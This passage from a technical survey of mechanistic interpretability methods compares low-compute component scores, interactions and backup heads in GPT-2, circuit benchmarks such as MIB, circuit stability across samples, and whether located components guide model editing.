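| Fisher information | 52.35 | 73.49 | 77.57 |
| Hessian | 52.81 | 73.63 | 78.16 |
| Running average of gradients | 50.10 | 71.38 | 75.05 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 47.29 | 70.44 | 73.89 |
| Product of the two averages | 52.00 | 73.57 | 78.25 |

Movement, Fisher information and the Hessian differ by less than one point in every column. The standard errors in the main experiments were around one point, so these differences are too small to rank the three methods. Movement is then the obvious choice because it takes almost no compute.

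Choosing weights by their average gradients did worse, and gave no benefit over no resetting, where accuracy was 50.23% with 20 examples and 72.33% with 200. Using average squared gradients did worse still, even though Fisher information is also an average of squared gradients. One possible reason is the common software shortcut of combining gradients before squaring them.

Cho and colleagues didn't include a random 20% of weights in this comparison, so it can't show how much any score improves on chance. It also measures how well the classifier learns, not whether the chosen weights produce a particular behaviour. Movement is less reliable for finding the weights that produce a behaviour because fine-tuning may change many weights for reasons unrelated to it.

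### A comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments ranks the same weights by gradient norm, gradient difference and a Hessian-based score, then compares each ranking with the weights' exact effects on a behaviour. Choosing weights to train or protect and finding copied regions in an image are different tasks from localising a behaviour. It therefore remains unclear whether a Hessian-based score finds components that a gradient difference would miss.

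Sun and colleagues measured neurons' exact effects on instruction following by transplanting the neurons' weights. Researchers could use these measurements to test all the low-compute scores at once. The controls should include random neurons from the same layers, weight size, weight movement, and the full product of weight change and gradient. The control prompts should differ from the behaviour prompts only in the instruction. If the rest of the training data served as the control set, the gradient difference could give nearly the same ranking as the gradient norm.

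## Interactions, redundancy and backup components

Researchers usually judge a score that takes little compute by how well it predicts the effect of intervening on each component alone. But even exact measurements of these isolated effects can be misleading, because the effect of one component can depend on the state of the others.

### Either one or both

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and the metric is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

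| A | B | Metric if either is enough | Metric if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 |
| removed | intact | 1 | 0 |
| intact | removed | 1 | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 |

If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, removing one alone leaves the metric unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. If the behaviour needs both, removing either one lowers the metric by 1. Each component then appears responsible for the whole effect, and their isolated effects add up to twice the joint effect.

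Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these cases OR gates and AND gates. They argue that a gradient ranking based on noising, which puts corrupted values into the clean run, misses both sides of an OR gate. A greedy search, which removes edges one at a time, deletes one side and then has to keep the other. A circuit needs only one side to reproduce the model's output, so a small circuit can be faithful and still omit a mechanism.

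Denoising, the reverse operation, reveals OR gates but misses AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions, which roughly doubles the compute. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both have additive effects. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, because an additive edge that passes only one of them would look like part of a gate.

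### Interactions in the Hessian

The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their isolated effects. For the earlier function $M(a,b) = 3a - a^2 + 2ab$, the joint effect is 4 and the isolated effects add up to 2, so the interaction is 2. The second-order expansion shows where it comes from:

$$M(1,1) - M(0,0) = \underbrace{3 + 0}_{\text{slopes}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(-2 + 0)}_{\text{diagonal}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{off-diagonal}} = 4.$$

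A diagonal Hessian correction includes the −1 and leaves out the 2.

The truth tables have the same structure. Let $a$ and $b$ now be the fractions of A and B that we remove. If either component is enough, we can write the metric as $1 - ab$. Both slopes are 0 at the intact model, and the off-diagonal second derivative of −1 gives the entire effect of removing both. If the behaviour needs both components, the metric is $(1-a)(1-b)$. Both slopes are −1, so adding them counts the loss twice, and the off-diagonal second derivative of +1 corrects this.

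Even a single patch can include an interaction, because the rest of the model also has a clean and a corrupted state. Changing $a$ from 0 to 1 in the example raises the metric by 2 while $b$ is 0, but by 4 while $b$ is 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a component's noising and denoising effects differ by

$$\delta_C^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_R,$$

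where $\delta_C$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_R$ is the change in what reaches later layers by other routes, and $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian averaged over the states between them. The difference is therefore small when the two prompts are similar.

Noising and denoising can rank the attention heads of GPT-2 small differently, depending on the task and the corrupted prompt. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 on indirect object identification with swapped names. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, and to 0.15 on the same test in GPT-2 medium. Neither ranking is complete, because noising gives low scores to backup heads, while denoising gives scores near zero to the heads that detect repeated names, which contribute only when other heads are active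 too.

Some circuit-discovery benchmarks unintentionally avoid this difficulty. They use small transformers compiled from hand-written programs so that the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no such interactions in 99 of 129 of these models, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in a trained model.

### Backup heads

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model is in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of its main name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured every head's direct effect on the output again and found that other heads had taken over the name movers' function. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers".

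Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were a product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, later found that one attention layer could compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that other components partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

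Compensation can hide the main heads as well as the backups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten heads and reports that the name movers 9.9 and 10.0 had almost no effect alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

Erramilli measured the effect of removing groups of heads together. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

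An even larger but less well-known interaction involves two heads in the circuit that suppress names copied by other heads. Averaged over eight prompt formats, removing these two heads raised the logit difference by 2.270, and removing the name movers lowered it by 0.304. These separate effects add up to an increase of 1.966, but removing both groups raised the logit difference by only 0.136, because the opposing heads have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

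*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether standard scores can find the eight backups among the 141 heads other than the name movers. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 0.5.

| Score | Area |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.581 |
| Exact removal, one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
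| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

Exact measurement did no better than the gradient scores, so more accurate estimates of isolated effects would not have helped. The method in the last row measures each head's effect with and without the name movers in place, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues also tried a gradient version of this comparison, which scored 0.938. Gradients can therefore find backups if researchers also compute them with the main heads removed.

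This approach requires researchers to already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the area fell to 0.40. The evidence is also weaker for other mechanisms, where the rank correlation between a head's score and the amount of repair it performed averaged only 0.12 across twelve tests.

### Too many combinations

When the group to remove is unknown, the obvious approach is to test every pair. For $n$ components, that takes $n(n-1)/2$ joint patches: 10,296 for the heads of GPT-2 small, 523,776 for those of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 680 million for the neurons of GPT-2 small. A Hessian-vector product along one component's patch gives that component's local interactions with all the others, so 144 products cover every pair of heads in GPT-2 small. These local interactions are second derivatives at the starting point, so they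 can differ from the interactions between full patches.

Testing pairs of components can miss a behaviour that has three interchangeable sources. Suppose the metric is $1 - abc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the fractions of each source removed. Removing one or two sources changes nothing, but removing all three lowers the metric by 1. All first and second derivatives are zero at the intact model, so even a complete Hessian predicts no effect. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible triples of heads, and larger groups are even more numerous.

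Higher-order interactions occur in practice. After accounting for all three pairs of head groups in the indirect-object circuit, Erramilli found a remaining three-way interaction of 0.319, or 0.601 when the removed heads' outputs were replaced with zeros instead of their averages. Gong and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by proving that the change in a component's effect after removing a chosen group equals the sum of all its interactions with that group, of every order.

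### Joint effects and learned masks

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (ACL 2026) measured the joint effects of components on gender bias in GPT-2 small. They replaced activations with values from a prompt with a gendered word changed, such as "he" for "she". Their metric $\ell$ is the relative change that the intervention causes in the ratio between two probabilities, that of a continuation that fits a stereotype and that of one that goes against it. For each pair of components, they subtracted the two separate effects from the joint effect.

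The differences among 36 heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 ranged from about −0.0004 to 0.005, which is small compared with the effect of 0.105 for the strongest single head in the model. The differences among the 12 MLP layers, tested on sentences about professions, ranged from about −37 to 11.

The large values for MLPs are hard to interpret because the metric is a ratio. Suppose two interventions act independently and each triples the ratio. Each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply the ratio by nine, for an effect of 8. This is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, which looks like an interaction, although the effects would add exactly on a logarithmic scale. Yan and colleagues didn't report the pairs on that scale, so we can't tell from their results which interactions occur inside the model and which the metric creates.

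To find a set of components with a large joint effect, they give each component a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its activation comes from the altered prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts all the mask values together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i).$$

The first term rewards a large effect, the second keeps the set small, and the third pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The penalties $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ grow during training, and the final set contains the components with values above 0.5.

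Starting every mask value at 0.5, as Yan and colleagues do, helps detect redundant components that a gradient at the intact model would miss. For the metric $1 - ab$, both slopes are zero at the intact model, where $a = b = 0$, but −0.5 halfway through both removals, where $a = b = 0.5$.

The table compares the mask with two simpler searches for heads in GPT-2 medium.

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
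|---|---|---|---|
| Take the heads with the largest single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Add the best remaining head at each step | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The mask comes close to the step-by-step search in a tiny fraction of the time. With at most 15% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, the mask achieves an effect of 8,655, compared with 141 for single-effect rankings. The gap is much smaller on a logarithmic scale, where the mask's effect is about 1.8 times as large.

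A mask produces one set of components and doesn't show which of them interact. The set also depends on the training objective. A mask trained to maximise the damage from an intervention has to include both components of a redundant pair, but a mask trained to find the smallest faithful circuit can leave one out.

### Regression on random ablations

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) estimate each component's effect while other components are also missing. Their method, component attribution via regression (COAR), removes a random 5% or 10% of the components, records the model's output on one example, and repeats this many times. A linear regression then gives each component a score, and the scores together predict the effect of removing any set of components.

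The scores were tested on new random ablations in three image classifiers. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The last column is for the method that multiplies each weight's change by its gradient.

| Model | Components | Ablations | COAR | Exact single removal | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
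| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

COAR predicts joint removals better than exact isolated effects do, but takes 2 to 22 times as many forward passes as removing each component once. Like the random-subset scores that Kramár and colleagues tested, COAR's scores include only a small part of each interaction, so regression on sparse ablations is a poor way to find backups. If each ablation removes 5% of the components, a component with one backup scores about 5% of the joint effect, and one with two backups about 0.25%.

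### Measuring pairs without testing each one

The regression can include interactions if it has a term for each product of two components. Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with 64 components, in which only four of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms were nonzero. A sparse regression recovered the interacting pairs from 64 to 72 measurements, each of which changed many components at once, whereas testing every pair separately would take 2,016 measurements. With access to gradients, one backward pass and 12 to 24 Hessian-vector products were enough.

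These savings depend on favourable conditions. There were few interactions, none involved more than two components, and the response was exactly quadratic, so local curvature gave the effects of full interventions. Erramilli recommends adding pair terms in a real model only if they improve predictions for new interventions. For the indirect-object heads, adding the interaction between name movers and opposing heads reduced the average prediction error from 0.386 to 0.259. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, adding terms for all 28 pairs of eight layer directions gave no detectable improvement.

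Whether an interaction exists also depends on the choice of components. Erramilli compiled a small transformer that detects "A followed by B". When the components included the finished detector, a sum of separate effects predicted the output perfectly. When they included only the current and previous tokens, the sum explained about half the variation, and an accurate prediction needed the product of the two.

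### Ablations chosen by an adversary

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split each weight matrix into simple pieces and train a second network to estimate how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, chooses the pieces so that removing any combination of unimportant ones should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

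Checking every combination is impossible, so training uses random partial removals and removals that gradient ascent selects to do as much damage as possible. If two pieces are redundant and the importance network marks both as unimportant, this search can remove both and expose the mistake. The rule also counts two pieces as important if they cancel each other, because removing either alone changes the output, even though removing both may be harmless.

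The method requires much more computation than scoring an existing set of components, because it must learn the pieces and search for damaging removals throughout training. Braun and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method still doesn't guarantee a complete list of backups. If either of two pieces is enough on its own, marking one as important satisfies the rule whatever happens to the other, and the training penalty on importance favours marking only one.

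## Testing whether the located parts account for the behaviour

Researchers judge a ranking of components, or a circuit built from one, by four standards:

- The scores agree with exact patching.
- The circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted.
- The circuit matches a mechanism that researchers already know.
- Changing the located parts changes the behaviour and little else.

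A method can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a behaviour needs component S, which every other task also needs, and either A or B, which are interchangeable. Patching S alone removes the behaviour, while patching A or B alone has no effect. A score that agrees perfectly with exact patching therefore ranks A and B no higher than components that play no part in the behaviour. A circuit of S and A is fully faithful but omits B. Removing A and B together stops only the behaviour, while removing S also breaks the other tasks.

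### The benchmark and its two measures

Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same prompts and models. Its circuit tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark leaves out pairings of model and task where the model usually fails, such as GPT-2 small on arithmetic.

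To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark gives everything outside it the values from the corrupted prompt and measures the logit difference $m$. Faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. If the full model scores 3, the fully patched model −1 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 3/4.

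Because faithfulness depends on circuit size, the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. It then estimates two areas, where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 when every circuit matches the full model, and it increases when circuits differ from the model in either direction. If faithfulness is 0 for circuits with less than half the edges and 2 for larger ones, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 1 instead of 0.

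Both measures depend mainly on large circuits. Circuits with at most 1% of the edges account for less than 2% of the score, although they are the ones researchers have the best hope of understanding. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from 0 when the circuit contains half the edges to 1 when it contains all of them.

### Planted circuits and the first rankings

Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so neither area shows whether a circuit is correct. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with 6 layers and 4 heads per layer to identify indirect objects using a circuit they had specified in advance. They followed the approach of InterpBench, an earlier collection of models with planted circuits. Because they knew the right edges, they could measure the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 at chance.

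The table shows this area and, for three combinations of model and task, CMD followed by CPR. The learned mask is uniform gradient sampling, which trains a value for each edge that sets how often the edge is kept. Information flow routes compare each component's output with the input of the next component, without gradients or interventions. IOI stands for indirect object identification.

| Method | Planted circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
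|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02, 2.30 | 0.49, 1.21 | 0.36, 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03, 1.82 | 0.01, 1.63 | 0.05, 0.77 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.03, 0.98 | 0.20, 1.17 |
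| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.60, 0.40 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all the tasks. Exact patching, which is perfect by the first standard, did worse than chance on the planted circuit. On Qwen-2.5, its CPR was within the range of the gradient methods, but its CMD was much worse. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, which may partly explain its poor results. They also note that the effects of patching edges separately may not predict the effect of patching many together. The random ranking scored 0.44 on the planted circuit, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths there are noise.

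For IOI in Qwen-2.5, plain edge attribution patching has a CPR of 0.26, which is no better than random, but a good CMD of 0.15. These results must come from different circuits, because a CPR of 0.26 implies a CMD of at least 0.74 for the same circuits. Mueller and colleagues built circuits from the edges with the highest scores for CPR and from those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The method apparently found the right edges but gave some of them the wrong sign.

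*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight pairs of model and task to InterpBench. But success on planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary models, because many small benchmark models lack the interactions that complicate the search in trained models.

Another test is whether a method recovers circuits that people worked out by hand, and here too the ranking of methods depends on the task. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns which components to keep, recovered the known indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small better than earlier methods. On Greater-Than it did worse than ACDC, which searches for circuits by patching edges exactly. The paper suggests that Greater-Than is harder to learn from because many different years are correct answers.

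### Ensembles and learned rankings

The benchmark became a public competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. They used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to remove, then averaged the result with the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching. The combined method's CPR on IOI was 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG.

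Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They resampled the training prompts many times and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.08 or less in eight of nine combinations of task and model. In the ninth, multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for unmodified EAP-IG.

Small leads in these results are weak evidence of a better method, because the competition scored entries on a private test set, while the baseline figures published beside them match Mueller and colleagues' results on the public one. On the private set, exact patching scored 2.39 in GPT-2 small, close to the best ensemble's 2.43.

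The leaderboard stayed open, and in September 2026 Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution, their method for learning a ranking of components, had taken first place. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Each training step chooses a random circuit size, softly patches the components ranked too low to be included, and adjusts all the scores to increase the logit difference. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training can account for interactions that averaging gradients misses.

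A CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. The method trains for this and succeeds at finding parts that support the answer, but such circuits don't reproduce the model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide failures at others, so they also measure how often circuits still favour the right answer, giving more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

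In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested the published Matryoshka circuits made of whole heads and MLPs on CMD, the benchmark's other measure, where lower is better. These circuits averaged about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 0.24 for circuits from the paper's own method, JuntaLearner. Matryoshka, which leads the benchmark on CPR, can therefore do much worse than another method on CMD.

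They also propose a summary that caps faithfulness at 1 and averages it over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. The choice of summary can change which method scores higher. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B, one method's circuits worked from the smallest sizes onwards, while another's failed until they included about 1% of the components, after which their faithfulness rose above 1. The second method scores higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scores higher on the capped logarithmic average (0.76 to 0.59).

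Comparing circuits of the same small size can reveal failures that are not visible in an average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC in models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful.

### Removing a circuit instead of keeping it

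Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do without the rest of the model, but not whether the intact model depends on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also patch the circuit and let activations elsewhere change in response. Their removal score is the resulting drop in the target behaviour as a fraction of the drop from patching every candidate head. Their specificity score is the removal score minus the average drop on other tasks. If removing ten heads eliminates 80% of the target behaviour and an average of 50% of the others, the specificity score is 0.3.

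The table shows averages over five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with more weight on small circuits. JuntaLearner learns its ranking by patching heads in sets that start large and gradually shrink. The attribution and exact-patching methods rank heads from most supportive to most opposing.

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
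| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka attribution nearly matched exact patching on faithfulness but did worse on removal and specificity. This is consistent with its training, which patches everything outside the circuit. EAP-IG did worse than plain edge attribution patching on all three measures, although it usually does better on MIB. In Qwen3, EAP-IG tended to select the same heads for different tasks, so removing them damaged several abilities at once.

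JuntaLearner scored only negligibly better than exact patching here, but it was faster. On the slowest Llama 3.1 8B task, its training took about 15 minutes, while exact patching took 97. Ranking the exact effects by absolute size, which ignores whether a head supports or opposes the behaviour, lowered the three scores to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. In these tests, separating supporting heads from opposing ones therefore mattered more than learning from sets.

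### How much a circuit changes with the sample

A circuit is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so another sample can give a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

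Méloux and colleagues repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average index was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to sharing 89%.

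Circuits from paraphrased prompts were more similar, with an average index of 0.799. The paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, a task on which the circuits often failed, so the higher average does not show that wording matters less than sampling.

The settings of the search can matter even more. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 17. The two circuits shared only four edges (an index of 0.098), yet their predictions differed from the full model's on nearly the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%. This is good evidence that similar performance doesn't identify a unique circuit.

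The corresponding result for indirect objects is less informative. Two of those circuits had only one edge in common, but they had only six and nine edges, and their predictions differed from the model's on 82% and 69% of prompts. Since neither circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well, the small overlap between them is weak evidence about the mechanism.

Some variation may come from real differences within a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of Gemma-2 2B separately for 64 kinds of addition, with one to eight digits in each number. Grouping the kinds whose edge rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher produced about five groups. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A single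 circuit averaged over all these sums would hide this difference.

### Consistent heads, specific neurons

Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit recurs across examples of its task and whether it is specific to that task. In five models, they selected the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks. A task's circuit contained the components selected for at least half of its examples. To measure specificity, they set the circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from setting the other five tasks' circuits to zero.

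| Circuit | Share of each example's circuit in the task circuit | Extra drop from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific. Much of the overlap came from MLPs, each of which contains thousands of neurons that may serve different purposes. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The specificity test may also be too harsh for these circuits, because it can't detect a difference between two circuits if removing either one reduces accuracy to zero.

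Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma-2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders gave nearly the same result as neurons, so switching to features didn't solve the problem.

The choice of method also affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLPs, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

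### What the comparison is with

Patching compares the clean run with an alternative, and the choice of alternative affects which components it reveals. In a multiple-choice prompt, moving the right answer from D to B reveals components that depend on its position. Replacing the letters A–D with the numbers 1–4, without moving the answers, reveals components that carry the symbol. If the alternative prompt changes both, patching can't separate the two kinds of component.

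Méloux and colleagues also found different circuits when they varied the amount of random noise added to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small. The overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate noise amplitude of about 0.2.

Researchers must also choose the value that replaces an activation. Suppose a component's activation is 10 on the clean prompt, 12 on the corrupted prompt and 11 on average over the dataset, and the metric is 12 minus the activation.

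| Replacement | New activation | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 12 | −2 |
| Average over the dataset | 11 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | +10 |

Replacing a component's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt pushes the model towards another answer, while replacing it with its average removes the information about this particular prompt. Setting the activation to zero takes it far outside its usual range, which here makes a component that supports the answer appear to work strongly against it. A fourth option, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

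Mueller and colleagues tried three of these choices in edge attribution patching. The table shows CMD, except in the last column, which gives the area under the ROC curve for the planted circuit.

| Replacement | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
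| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Replacement values from the corrupted prompt gave the most faithful circuits, but the faithfulness test used the same values, which favoured them. On the planted circuit, the other two kinds of replacement did slightly better. Readers therefore need to know which replacement was used in the test to interpret a circuit's faithfulness. Some findings hold for more than one kind of replacement, as Li and Subramani showed by repeating their tests with averages instead of zeros.

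### Does location show where to edit?

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layer where activation patching had the largest effect wasn't the best layer for editing a fact. Using Datta and colleagues' weight scores to choose layers improved editing only slightly, so the question remains open.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was located correctly, because training can compensate for a poor choice of weights. In the example with interchangeable components A and B, suppose a researcher finds only A and trains its weights to stop the behaviour. The training loss also reflects B's contribution, so training can make A cancel B's output, and the edit succeeds even though the researcher never found B.

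Side effects are more informative. Arora and colleagues restored the top 1% of weights to their values before fine-tuning. Choosing those weights with a learned ranking changed the target behaviour more than choosing them with averaged gradients, but did much less damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. A good test of location would be to make equally large edits to the located weights and to random weights from the same layers, then compare the damage to unrelated abilities.

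Li and Subramani's results suggest that edits to whole MLPs will often affect other tasks, and that edits to selected neurons should be more precise. But the neurons found on one group of examples may not include those that produce the same behaviour on others. Researchers should therefore test such edits on prompts they didn't use to find the neurons.

A location can also become outdated, because updating the weights may change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines the pitfalls of relying on a fixed location in "locate-then-update" methods, which find a circuit for the target data and then update the model, for example by gradient ascent or preference optimisation. Li and Subramani found that circuits can change in this way during pretraining. In OLMo-2 1B, the share of components that recurred across examples was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and declined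 afterwards. A long series of edits may therefore require repeating the localisation along the way.
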